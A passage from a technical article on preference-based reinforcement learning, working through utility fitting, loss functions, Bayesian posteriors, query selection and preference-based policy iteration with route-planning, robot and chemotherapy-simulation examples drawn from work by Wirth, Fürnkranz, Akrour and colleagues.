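Each answer therefore restricts the weights. Route C has one point less speed than A and one point more smoothness, so the expert's preference for C requires −θ₁ + θ₂ > 0. Route A has two points more speed than B and one point less smoothness, so the preference for A requires 2θ₁ − θ₂ > 0. Together, the two answers give

θ₁ < θ₂ < 2θ₁

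In other words, a point of smoothness is worth more than one point of speed but less than two.

This is enough to rank A and D, which the expert was never asked to compare. Route A has one point less speed than D and one point more smoothness, the same trade that the expert accepted in preferring C to A. Every pair of weights in the range therefore ranks A above D. This conclusion assumes that a point of smoothness is worth the same at every score. An expert who cares about smoothness only above a score of 1 could prefer C to A and A to B, but would prefer D to A.

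The comparison between B and D remains open. B has three points less speed and two points more smoothness, so it wins only if θ₂ is more than 1.5 times θ₁. Two pairs of weights that agree with both of the expert's answers give opposite results:

| Route | Speed | Smoothness | Utility with weights (1, 1.2) | Utility with weights (1, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
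| C | 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

More than one utility function fits the answers, so the utility is underdetermined. This doesn't matter if the van can take any of the four routes, because C comes first with every pair of weights in the range. Wirth and colleagues make the general point that the agent doesn't have to recover the expert's true criterion, only a utility with the same best policy.

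The disagreement matters if roadworks close A and C, since the van must then choose between B and D. It can also matter when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one turn always leads to route A, while another leads to C or B with equal probability, depending on traffic. With weights (1, 1.2), the van should take the turn to A, which has a utility of 4.2, because the uncertain turn has an expected utility of 3.9. With weights (1, 1.8), it should take the uncertain turn, which has an expected utility of 5.1, compared with 4.8 for A. The expert's answers rank these three routes, but the choice of turn also depends on whether the gap in utility between C and A is larger than the gap between A and B.

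### What counts as a good fit?

So far, some weights have agreed with every answer. If the expert makes mistakes, there may be no such weights, and the method needs a loss function to determine which answers the utility gets wrong. The loss function gives each answer a penalty that depends on d, and the method chooses the weights with the lowest total penalty. Most methods use a loss that varies continuously with d. The more obvious loss, 1 for each answer the utility gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right, is hard to minimise because a small change in the weights usually leaves the total unchanged.

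With weights (1, 1.5), both of the expert's answers have a difference of +0.5. If the expert had instead said that A was better than C, the difference for that answer would be −0.5. Three common losses treat these cases as follows:

| Loss | Formula | Cost at d = +0.5 | Cost at d = −0.5 | Cost at d = +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Piecewise linear | −d if d is positive, −2d otherwise | −0.5 | 1 | −5 |
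| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−d)) | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The hinge loss penalizes even a correct answer if the difference is below 1, but it doesn't fall any further beyond 1. The piecewise-linear loss adds twice as much for a wrong difference as it subtracts for a right one of the same size, and it keeps falling without limit as the right difference grows. The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, which is 0.62 for a difference of +0.5 and 0.38 for −0.5. This loss also keeps falling as the difference grows, but more and more slowly.

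All three need something to stop the weights from growing. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the order of the routes unchanged but makes every difference ten times as large. If the weights already agree with the answers, this lowers the loss, unless it is a hinge loss that has already reached zero. The ranking support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss, therefore adds a penalty for large weights. If the penalty is light enough for both differences to reach 1, the van's weights are (2, 3), which give B and D 8 points each. The tie comes from the penalty, since the expert has said nothing about B and D.

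The piecewise-linear loss gives a different result. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) used it with every weight limited to between −1 and 1. For the van, this produces weights of (1, 1), so C, A and D all score 4, even though the expert preferred C to A. Weights of (0.6, 1) would have agreed with both answers, with differences of 0.4 and 0.2, but weights of (1, 1) give differences of 0 and 1. This loss favours the larger total, so it can fail to match one answer if that increases the difference on another by more.

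### One utility or a distribution over utilities

A method can keep the single utility that fits best, or it can record how probable each utility is given the answers. Bayes' theorem gives this distribution, called the posterior:

Pr(θ | answers) ∝ Pr(θ) × ∏ᵢ Pr(answerᵢ | θ)

Here Pr(θ) is the probability of the weights before any answers, and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose there are only three candidates for the van, (1, 1.2), (1, 1.8) and (1, 0.5), all equally probable at the start. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expert's two answers together have probability 0.38 for each of the first two candidates. The candidate (1, 0.5) ranks C and A in the wrong order, but the answers still have probability 0.31 for it, since the expert might have made a mistake. The posterior probabilities are therefore about 35.5% for each of the first two candidates and 29% for the third. The two answers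 have only slightly lowered the third candidate's probability, and they don't distinguish between the first two.

How quickly the posterior narrows depends on how often the method expects the expert to be wrong. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, assume that the expert never errs when the utility difference is larger than some threshold, and that below it the chance of an error rises steadily to one half as the difference shrinks to zero. They don't know the threshold, so they average over all values from 0 to a maximum M. The probability that the expert prefers an option whose utility is higher by d then works out as

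P = 1/2 + (d / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / d)), for d between 0 and M

With M = 1, the expert is right about 67% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, 92% when they differ by 0.5, and always when they differ by 1 or more. Akrour and colleagues let the threshold vary from one answer to the next, because with a fixed threshold one unusually bad mistake could permanently rule out the correct utility function. Varying the threshold slows learning, but it also allows for experts who change their minds.

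Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann wanted their posterior to favour weights that agree with as many answers as possible. Given N answers, they set the probability of each to 1/N times its logistic probability, plus (N − 1)/N if the weights agree with that answer. With ten answers, each one the weights agree with contributes a factor of at least 0.95, and each one they disagree with contributes at most 0.05. The logistic term mainly distinguishes between weights that agree with the same number of answers.

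If the utility is linear, a route's average score over the posterior equals its score under the average weights, so the agent can choose a policy using only those average weights. For example, if (1, 1.2) and (1, 1.8) are equally probable, the agent should act as if the weights were (1, 1.5). The spread of the posterior matters more when the agent decides what to ask, because it shows where the utilities that are still plausible disagree.

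### Scoring a junction, a route or a single turn

A utility can measure how good a single state's future, a whole trajectory, or a single step is. Wirth and colleagues call these value-based, return-based and reward-based utilities, after the corresponding quantities in ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Kind of utility | What it scores | Who works out which step mattered | How the agent finds a policy | Use in a new environment |
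|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based | the long-term prospects from a state | the expert | choose the action that leads to the best next state, using a transition model | difficult |
| Return-based | a whole trajectory or policy | nobody | search through policies, or plan | possible if the same features still describe the task |
| Reward-based | a single state or action | the algorithm | standard reinforcement learning, or planning | easy |

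The chess programs trained on annotators' marks used value-based utilities. Such a utility makes it simple to choose an action, but the score of a state depends on everything that can happen afterwards. In route planning, for example, if a closed bridge reopens, every junction on the way to it needs a new score, even though the expert's tastes have not changed.

A return-based utility, such as the van's utility for whole routes, avoids credit assignment by ignoring the order of events. The agent can use it to rank finished trajectories but not to find which turn to change, so methods of this kind usually generate complete policies and keep the best. Kupcsik and colleagues (2015), whose experiments Wirth and colleagues describe, used a robot arm that hands a bottle to a person. They scored the policy's parameters directly, together with a description of the situation, so that the robot could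 assess a new policy without running it. This suits real robots because every trial takes time, but it probably works only when the policy has few parameters.

A reward-based utility can be learned from comparisons of whole trajectories if the trajectory's features are sums over its steps. Let φ(sₜ, aₜ) be the features of one step. Then

U(τ) = θ · ∑ₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ) = ∑ₜ θ · φ(sₜ, aₜ)

where θ · φ means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The left-hand form is the score of a whole trajectory, which the expert's answers can fix. The right-hand form uses the same weights to score each step, so fitting the weights also does the credit assignment. If the expert keeps preferring routes with fewer cobbled streets, the weight on cobbles becomes negative and every cobbled street loses points. Wirth and colleagues say that methods leave out the discount factor when adding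 up the steps, because an expert who compares two finished trajectories shouldn't have to count later steps for less.

With a score for every step, the agent can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it can keep the scores when the environment changes. For example, a cobbled street is just as rough after a closed bridge reopens. This requires a stronger assumption, that the expert's judgement is a sum of separate judgements about steps. The assumption fails if the expert minds the second sharp turn more than the first, unless the state records how many sharp turns there have been.

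### Choosing the next question

The van example shows how much the choice of question matters. The agent would learn nothing by asking about A and D, because it can already infer the answer. It also knows that the ratio of θ₂ to θ₁ lies between 1 and 2, and asking about B and D would halve that range by showing whether the ratio is above or below 1.5.

But if the agent only needs to find a good route, this question is unnecessary too, because C is the best of the four whatever the answer is. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues distinguish learning the expert's whole utility from finding the option the expert likes best, which can take fewer questions.

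The expected utility of selection is one criterion for finding the best option. The agent calculates the average utility of the trajectory the expert would choose if shown a new one next to the best so far. Suppose the weights (1, 1.2) and (1, 1.8) are equally probable, the best route so far is C, and the agent has found a new route E with a speed of 0.5 and a smoothness of 3.

| Route shown next to C | Expert's choice if the weights are (1, 1.2) | Expert's choice if the weights are (1, 1.8) | Expected utility of selection |
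|---|---|---|---|
| D | C, with 4.4 | C, with 5.6 | 5.00 |
| E | C, with 4.4 | E, with 5.9 | 5.15 |

E's expected utility is 5.0, the same as C's, so the agent can expect no gain from switching to E without asking the expert. Asking is still worthwhile, because the agent can switch if the expert likes E and keep C otherwise.

Averaging over all the utilities that fit the comparisons is infeasible with hundreds of weights. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaces the average with two support vector machines, one trained as if the expert will prefer the new trajectory and the other as if the expert will prefer the old one. The first machine's score for the new trajectory and the second's score for the old one are used in place of the averages for the two cases. Each case counts for less if its assumed answer is hard to reconcile with the expert's earlier answers. The approximation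 worked well in tests with an artificial utility of 10 to 100 dimensions, but became worse as the number of dimensions grew.

Researchers have since proposed many other ways to choose questions. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, trained several utility functions on different samples of the answers and asked about the clips on which the functions' predictions differed most. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) is a software library for trying out such methods.

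### A robot in a maze

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) introduced the first method in this series by Akrour's group. The method relied on a bonus for new behaviour to choose questions, which depended on the states a policy visited. The bonus grew after a new policy beat all the earlier ones and shrank after one failed to.

They had swarms of small robots in mind, for which nobody could write a reward function or build a good simulator. The robot had eight infrared sensors and two motors, and a neural network with 121 parameters controlled it. Since the designers couldn't supply features such as the distance to the target, the robot made its own. It grouped similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, and the features of a trajectory were the fractions of time that the robot spent in each cluster. A ranking support vector machine then learned a weight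 for each cluster. (Wirth and colleagues list the method under both return-based and reward-based utilities. It scores whole trajectories, but the weight of a cluster can also be read as a score for being in that state.)

In the main experiment, the robot had to cross a maze in which many places looked the same to its sensors. A program stood in for the expert and ranked one policy above another if it brought the robot closer to the target or got it there sooner. Over 41 runs, the robot reached the target after showing the expert an average of 39 policies. An evolutionary search that had the expert compare its candidates directly, without learning a utility, needed 140. On a second task, in which two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, using the utility made learning about ten times as fast.

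The count of 39 understates how much work the method took. The expert ranked each new policy among all the earlier ones, and a ranking of 39 policies contains 741 pairwise comparisons. The robot also tried 70 candidates before each question, so by the time it reached the target it had run about 2,600 policies that the expert never saw. Running that many is practical in a simulator, which Akrour and colleagues used for reproducibility, but much less practical on the real robots the method was meant for.

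In this maze, the choice of features mattered more than the bonus for new behaviour. When Akrour and colleagues fitted the utility to the 121 network parameters instead of the robot's behaviour, the method was no faster than the search without a utility. Policies with similar parameters may deserve very different scores, because a small change in a parameter can make a robot turn left instead of right at a wall. A search for new behaviour alone did poorly in the maze, although it had beaten their method on a much smaller problem, a grid of 16 squares.

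### Fifteen questions about chemotherapy

APRIL kept the clusters and the ranking support vector machine but replaced the bonus with the expected utility of selection. The expert now compared each new trajectory only with the best so far, giving a single yes or no each time. Akrour and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, averaging over 101 runs. One was a version of Zhao and colleagues' cancer simulation, with twelve months of treatment instead of six. The other was the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill.

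On the cancer task, inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration, found the best policy in its second round, and APRIL caught up after 15 questions. On the mountain car, inverse reinforcement learning needed about seven rounds, and APRIL again caught up after 15 questions. The evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES had not caught up on either task by the end of the experiments.

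Giving fifteen one-word answers is easier than providing an expert demonstration. However, the simulated expert preferred whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. That sum weights the two equally, the kind of arbitrary choice that Fürnkranz and colleagues had avoided by treating two patients as incomparable when one had the smaller tumour and the other the lower toxicity. The experiment shows that APRIL can recover a trade-off from a few consistent answers. Real doctors might not apply the same trade-off every time, but Akrour and colleagues added random noise to the patients' progress and not to the expert's answers.

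Akrour and colleagues developed *Programming by Feedback* to handle unreliable experts. It kept the expected utility of selection but used the posterior described above, which allows for errors. They report that it solved several benchmark problems with only a handful of interactions, and that they also used it to program a Nao, a small humanoid robot.

### Does the agent need clever questions?

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann doubted that it did. In each round, their agent ran its policy ten times, took the trajectory with the highest expected utility and asked the expert to compare it with the best so far. The agent did not look for where the utility was most uncertain. Its trajectories varied because the policy chose actions partly at random. To keep this randomness from disappearing too soon, they limited the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions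 differ, between each new policy and the last.

They compared three ways of fitting the utility: minimizing the piecewise-linear loss, taking the most probable weights under their posterior, and taking the average weights under it. The agent asked two questions in the first round and one in each later round, and a program answered them using a hidden reward.

| Task | Weights to learn | Rounds | Result |
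|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, with similar rewards on many squares | 25 | 25 | the piecewise-linear fit did best, and the new method beat *Programming by Feedback* |
| Balancing a bicycle | 400 | 25 | the average weights and the piecewise-linear fit did best, with almost equal results |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 700 | 40 | the piecewise-linear fit improved fastest at first, but the most probable weights reached the final level sooner |
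| Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing up to a target height | 300 | 15 | only the piecewise-linear fit ran, with a median reward of −211.3 |

On the acrobot, an earlier method that learns a preference model reached only −385.2 under the same set-up. The two methods also differ in how they improve the policy, so this doesn't show that learning a utility caused the difference in scores. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann made sure that every acrobot run produced a preference within the first three rounds, because a random policy seldom reaches the target.

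The agent learned the 300 weights for the acrobot from 16 answers. That is too few to determine the weights, so many utility functions must have fitted the answers equally well, but the policy still improved. Similarly, in the van example, the agent could find the best route without knowing how B compares with D.

The piecewise-linear fit was also much faster, taking less than a tenth of a second, while drawing samples from the posterior took between 80 and 150 seconds. Since the posterior gave no consistent advantage, the faster fit looks like the better choice for these tasks. But the comparison didn't test the two things a posterior is best for, because the simulated expert made no mistakes and the agent didn't use the posterior's spread to choose its questions. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann planned to study noisy answers later. Their conclusion that complex directed exploration "might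 be unnecessary" is fair for tasks where a somewhat random policy already produces useful variety, but less convincing for tasks like the acrobot, where the experimenters had to step in to make sure there was something to compare.

### What the features leave out

A linear utility can depend only on its features, and somebody usually has to choose them. Wirth and colleagues point out that choosing them requires expert knowledge, which preference-based learning was supposed to make less necessary. The designer no longer has to say how much weight to give smoothness, for example, but still has to realise that it matters and find a way to measure it.

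Automatic features reduce this work but have drawbacks. In Akrour's clustering, the number of clusters grows exponentially as the grouping becomes finer, while coarse clusters combine situations that the expert would judge differently. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann built their features for the continuous tasks around states that the agent had visited, so a state far from all of these has almost no features to score. Neural networks, which Christiano and colleagues used, can learn their own features but generally need many more comparisons.

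Errors in the utility also affect some policies more than others. Suppose a utility is right on average, but overrates some routes by a point and underrates others by a point. The agent picks the route with the highest score, so it is more likely to choose one that the utility overrates. This effect grows as the agent searches more routes. This is one reason to keep asking the expert about the policy's latest trajectories.

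The expert may also judge by something the agent can't observe, as with the street near the school. The resulting error is hardest to notice when the missing information is correlated with a feature the agent does observe. Suppose the expert preferred C to A only because A has a toll, and the agent knows nothing about tolls. The fitted utility function will still give a point of smoothness more weight than a point of speed. It is consistent with every answer so far, but it will lead the agent to send the van down slow, smooth roads even where the fast ones have no toll.

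## How does a method learn the preference relation without a utility?

A linear utility combines all the expert's answers into a few weights, so an error in one weight changes the score of every route. Preference-based policy iteration, the method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, only needs to predict which actions are better in each state, so it doesn't need a score that holds across all states.

### One round of the algorithm

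Policy iteration means testing the current policy, building a better one from the results, and repeating. The preference-based version starts from a random policy and works as follows:

1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each of these states, simulate every available action, following the current policy after that first action. Such a simulated run is called a rollout. Because of chance, each action needs several.
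3. Compare the rollouts for each pair of actions. If one action does significantly better, record that it is preferred in this state. If neither does, record nothing for this pair.
4. Train one classifier for each pair of actions. Given a description of a state, it outputs a number between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly it favours the first action over the second.
5. Let the new policy rank the actions in any state by adding up these outputs, and take the top one.
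6. Start again with the new policy, until it stops improving or the algorithm reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The classifiers extend the results to states that the algorithm did not sample. Repeating the process keeps the comparisons up to date as the policy changes. For example, once the van's policy has learned to take the awkward exit at the end of the narrow lane, the next round's comparisons favour the lane.

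### Adding up the votes

Suppose the van is at a junction where three turns lead to routes A, B and C. The three classifiers give C a 0.62 chance of beating A, A a 0.62 chance of beating B, and C a 0.73 chance of beating B. Each comparison divides one vote between two routes, so A receives 0.62 from its comparison with B and 0.38 from its comparison with C.

| Turn towards | Vote against A | Vote against B | Vote against C | Total |
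|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.38 | – | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.73 | – | 1.35 |

The ranking is C, A, B, and the van turns towards C. The Bradley–Terry model gives these three probabilities for utilities of 5, 4.5 and 4, but the algorithm never needs to find those utilities. The classifiers don't have to be consistent with each other. They could predict that C beats A, A beats B and B beats C, which no utility function can represent.

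A simpler method gives each classifier one whole vote. Here the ranking would be the same, with two votes for C, one for A and none for B. But suppose C has a 0.55 chance of beating A and a 0.60 chance of beating B, while A has a 0.90 chance of beating B. With whole votes, C still comes first because it wins both of its comparisons. With divided votes, A comes first with 1.35 to C's 1.15, because A is so likely to beat B. Dividing the votes is more sensible if 0.55 means that the classifier can hardly tell C from A, but less so if it reflects a small, real advantage.

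### Comparing policies whose outcomes are only partly ordered

Voting chooses an action, but it doesn't define when one policy is better than another. Without rewards, policies have no average return to compare, and some trajectories may be incomparable.

Fürnkranz and colleagues start from stochastic dominance, a standard way to compare probability distributions. If all outcomes can be ranked, one policy dominates another when, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to achieve that outcome or a better one. When some outcomes can't be compared, they use a generalisation by Massey (1987). For each outcome, they take the set containing that outcome and everything at least as good, which excludes anything that can't be compared with it. The dominant policy must be at least as likely as the other to produce an outcome in each of these sets.

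Their example has four outcomes. W is the worst, Z is the best, and X and Y lie between them and are incomparable with each other. In cancer treatment, X might be low toxicity with a large tumour, and Y high toxicity with a small one.

| Outcome | Probability under policy 1 | Probability under policy 2 | Chance of this or better, policy 1 | Chance of this or better, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
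| W | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

For X, "this or better" means X or Z, so policy 1 scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Policy 1 is at least as good in every row and therefore dominates policy 2. It produces X less often only because it produces Z much more often. For many other pairs of policies, neither dominates, so several policies can be optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates them.

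Under this definition, a gamble that most people would reject can also dominate. Suppose policy 1 instead produces W half the time and Z half the time, while policy 2 produces W and Z 10% of the time each and X and Y 40% of the time each. Both policies have a 0.5 chance of "X or better" and a 0.5 chance of "Y or better", and policy 1 has the higher chance of Z. Policy 1 therefore dominates, although it is five times as likely to produce the worst outcome, W. This happens because none of the sets contains X, Y and Z but not W. Adding that set would stop policy 1 from dominating, since it avoids W only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for policy 2. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe their choice of sets as only one reasonable option, so their framework allows the addition.

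The algorithm compares actions in one state at a time and never calculates dominance between policies. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open the question of when these local preferences between actions are enough to recover a policy that is optimal overall.

### Better on average or better more often

If the simulator gives rewards, the algorithm can decide which action did better in the rollouts by comparing each action's average reward. Otherwise, it can pair up the rollouts, count how many times each action wins, and use a sign test to check that the difference is unlikely to be chance.

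Counting needs no scale, but it ignores how much better the winner was. Suppose turning left gets the van there one minute sooner than turning right in nine runs out of ten, and thirty minutes later in the tenth. Left wins the count nine to one but is about two minutes slower on average, so a driver who cares about total time should turn right. In preliminary experiments on the control tasks described below, Fürnkranz and colleagues found essentially the same pattern of results with both methods, so the distinction may not have mattered there.

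### Poles and cars

The control tasks were the mountain car, in which the agent drives a car out of a valley, and the inverted pendulum, in which it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. Both normally have three actions: pushing left, pushing right and doing nothing. Fürnkranz and colleagues also divided the same range of forces into 5, 9 and 17 levels, and they added random noise to every action. A policy succeeded if it balanced the pole for more than 1,000 steps (100 seconds) or got the car out in fewer than 75 steps.

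They compared their method with two baselines. One was the algorithm of Lagoudakis and Parr, which learns from a state only if a single action is significantly better than all the others. The other used the same states but trained pairwise classifiers on comparisons between the best action and each alternative. It differed from their method only in omitting states with no clear best action and comparisons among the other actions. They ran each method ten times under each of 75 combinations of the number of states, the number of rollouts and the strictness of the statistical test.

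As the number of actions grew, the highest success rate of both baselines fell, while that of preference-based policy iteration stayed roughly constant. It also usually needed fewer simulated actions to reach a given success rate. Pairwise classifiers alone can't explain this, because the second baseline had them too. The extra comparisons must have made the difference, and there were many of them:

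| Task | Number of actions | States that gave the baselines any training data | States that gave preference-based policy iteration any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

Nine actions form 36 pairs. In an average state on the pendulum, the preference-based method obtained a clear result for about 20 of these pairs, while the second baseline did so for about two.

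Fürnkranz and colleagues also tested a variant that tries only two randomly chosen actions in each state but visits more states. With five actions, this variant learned about as much from each comparison as the full method did, but it needed more simulation. Ten sets of rollouts give up to 20 comparisons if they cover all five actions in two states, but at most five if they cover two actions in each of five states. Trying every action is therefore more efficient when simulation is the limiting factor. If a person has to make each comparison, the variant is no worse, and nobody has to judge every pair in a state.

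In these experiments, the simulator's rewards determined every comparison, with no human judgments. This made it possible to test the method against an algorithm that needs rewards, but the results don't show how well the method would work with human answers.

### Chemotherapy without a price on death

The cancer simulation also used numerical outcomes (each simulated patient's survival, tumour size and toxicity), but only their order. The agent chose one of four doses each month, from 0.1 to 1.0, and trained on 1,000 simulated patients. For every pair of doses in a state, the algorithm compared ten pairs of rollouts and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. The researchers used a one-sided test at the 10% level, so eight wins to two are enough if all ten pairs are comparable.

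On the 200 test patients, the learned policy's lower death rate was statistically significant at the 5% level. Fürnkranz and colleagues also plotted average toxicity against average tumour size. Each of the four fixed doses gave a different trade-off, and none was better than another on both measures. They then checked whether randomly assigning each patient one fixed dose throughout, for example the low dose for half the patients and the high dose for the other half, could do just as well as the learned policy. Such a mixture could beat a policy that picked a random dose every month, but no mixture could beat the learned policy on both measures. The learned policy had evidently learned to adjust the dose to the patient's condition.

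This approach avoids choosing a penalty for death, but counting wins introduces another trade-off, because one death counts as much as one slightly worse recovery. Suppose one dose leads to less toxicity and a smaller tumour in nine pairs of rollouts, and in the tenth the patient dies under that dose but survives under the other. The dose that led to the death wins nine to one. This probably happened less in the experiment than it could have, because many pairs in which both patients survived would have been incomparable and counted for neither dose, so survival would have decided more of the comparisons.

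Incomparability also disappears once the classifiers vote. If two doses are comparable in only a few states, their classifier learns from those states but still gives an output in all the others. The vote then ranks all the doses, even where two of them are incomparable under the researchers' definition.

Doctors would struggle to supply this many comparisons. Four doses form six pairs, so each state requires 60 comparisons of rollouts. If the algorithm sampled only one state per training patient, each round would require 60,000 comparisons. Even at four seconds per comparison, roughly what Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed for short video clips, a round would take about 67 hours of work, and the algorithm could run for ten rounds.

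### Learning from the rest of the trajectory

In *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Wirth attributes much of this inefficiency to the fact that the algorithm uses a comparison between two trajectories only to judge their first actions and ignores everything the agent did afterwards. Wirth and Fürnkranz had already proposed a remedy in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* (2013). If both trajectories pass through the same state and the agent takes different actions there, the comparison may also be evidence about those actions.

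Suppose two routes pass through the same two junctions, the drivers turn differently at both, and the expert prefers route 1. Before the expert answers, each turn on route 1 is equally likely to be better or worse than the one on route 2. Wirth and Fürnkranz assume that the chance that the expert prefers a route equals the share of junctions at which its driver took the better turn.

| Better turns on route 1 | Probability before the answer | Chance that the expert prefers route 1 | Probability after the answer |
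|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

If only one turn was better, there is an even chance that it was the turn at the first junction. The probability that route 1 took the better turn there is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. The same holds for the second junction. With K shared states, the general result is

Pr(the preferred trajectory took the better action in a given shared state) = (K + 1) / 2K

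This is 1 for a single shared state, 0.75 for two and 0.55 for ten. One comparison now provides evidence about many actions, but the evidence about each weakens as their number grows.

The formula gives every shared junction the same credit, so it takes many answers to tell which turn mattered. Suppose the route that turns left at the first junction is always preferred, and the second turn makes no difference. Turning left at the first junction then receives 0.75 each time. Turning left at the second junction appears equally often on preferred and rejected routes, so it receives 0.75 half the time and 0.25 the other half, which averages 0.5.

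All this assumes that the reason for the preference lies in the shared states. That would be true if the agent acted optimally everywhere else, but it doesn't know the optimal policy, so it follows its current best estimate. If route 1 took the correct turn at a shared junction and then got lost in side streets that route 2 never entered, the expert will prefer route 2, and the method will wrongly attribute that preference to the turn at the junction.

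Wirth and Fürnkranz also replaced the vote with a formula that turns pairwise probabilities into one probability per action. For the three turns at the van's junction, the formula gives C about 0.50, A 0.31 and B 0.19. The agent uses these probabilities to decide how often to try each action, so it doesn't have to simulate every action each time.

A second method, from Wirth and Fürnkranz's *EPMC* (2013), assumes that every step contributes about equally to a trajectory's total reward. Suppose each minute on the road carries the same penalty, and two routes of 10 and 20 minutes pass through a common junction four minutes after the start. The shorter route then has 60% of its penalty still to come, and the longer one 80%. The method is given only the expert's preference for the shorter route, so it cautiously treats the total penalties as nearly equal. It estimates that the penalty for continuing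 on the shorter route is about three quarters (60/80) of the penalty for continuing on the longer one. If such an estimate contradicts the expert's preference, the method discards the estimate as a probable error.

On the mountain car, the inverted pendulum and the acrobot, *EPMC* did better than the earlier method based on probabilities. It learned somewhat more slowly than SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that receives numerical rewards, but its final policies were almost as good or better. These tasks may suit *EPMC* unusually well. Wirth argues that the assumption fits many real problems, including any search for the shortest path, while Wirth and colleagues warn that many domains violate it. The assumption also partly brings back what a preference model was meant to avoid, since it implies that a hidden numerical reward produces the expert's preferences.

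### How many actions can it handle?

Since preference models need no common scale, they can apply different criteria in different states. A classifier can rank the smoother turn higher near a hospital, however slow it is, and the faster one higher on a motorway. A linear utility could do this only if its designer had included a feature for smoothness near hospitals.

The method needs a classifier for each pair of actions, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of actions. This affects computing time less than it might seem, because training time depends on how many comparisons the algorithm has observed, not on how many pairs exist, and with k actions it can find the winner of the vote by consulting only about k log k classifiers. Fürnkranz and colleagues consider memory the main obstacle. They point out that researchers had used the same technique to assign labels to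 documents and other data with up to 1,000 possible labels, which requires almost half a million classifiers. A robot can easily exceed that number. If an arm has seven joints and each can move forwards, move backwards or stay still, there are 2,187 combined actions and about 2.4 million pairs.

All the preference-model methods that Wirth and colleagues surveyed also required a discrete set of actions. A steering angle, for example, can take any value in a range, so a designer has to divide the range into steps. Coarse steps make the driving clumsy, and fine steps make neighbouring actions hard to tell apart. In the pendulum task, the share of pairs with a clear result fell from 63% with three actions to 54% with nine. The two methods of 2013 are even more restricted, because they keep a table with an entry for each state and pair of actions, and they learn about later actions only when two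 trajectories pass through exactly the same state. A single neural network that takes descriptions of any two options as input can replace the separate classifiers and tables, and later preference models use this approach to compare two answers from a language model.

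## How can a policy be found directly from comparisons?

An agent with a preference model still has to count votes before it can act. Direct policy learning removes this step by using the comparisons to set the policy's parameters. For example, the van's policy might score each street on width, traffic and surface, with an adjustable weight for each feature, and usually choose the street with the highest score.

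The surveys of 2013 and 2017 cover two designs, Wilson's probabilities for policies and Busa-Fekete's ranking of them.

### Which policy does the expert have in mind?

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and can recognise behaviour that resembles it. The expert watches two trajectories that start in the same state and says which is more like the target. The trajectories are usually much shorter than the whole task, which makes them easier to judge.

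To work out how well a policy fits an answer, the method needs a distance between trajectories. Wilson and colleagues compare the two trajectories step by step and add up the differences between their states and between their actions:

f(τ, τ′) = ∑ₜ (‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖)

Let d(τ, θ) be the average distance between τ and the trajectories that a policy with parameters θ would produce from the same starting state. If θ is the target policy, the probability that the expert prefers τ₁ is

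P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | θ) = Φ((d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ)) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function, and σ determines how often the expert makes mistakes. The formula printed in the 2017 survey swaps the two distances, which would favour policies that behave more like the rejected trajectory. This must be a slip, because Wirth and colleagues say in the accompanying text that the likelihood is high for policies closer to the preferred trajectory.

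Suppose the expert prefers τ₁ to τ₂, σ is 1, and there are three candidate policies, all equally probable at first.

| Candidate | Average distance from τ₁ | Average distance from τ₂ | Probability of the answer | Probability of the candidate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 3 | 0.84 | 51% |
| Fast | 3.5 | 3 | 0.31 | 19% |
| Erratic | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 30% |

The last column comes from Bayes' theorem, which here gives a distribution over policies instead of utilities. Only the difference between a policy's distances to the two trajectories matters, so the erratic policy is more probable than the fast one, although it behaves less like the preferred trajectory. Further answers would be needed to rule out the erratic policy.

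Direct preference optimization also uses a policy to score behaviour, though in a different way.

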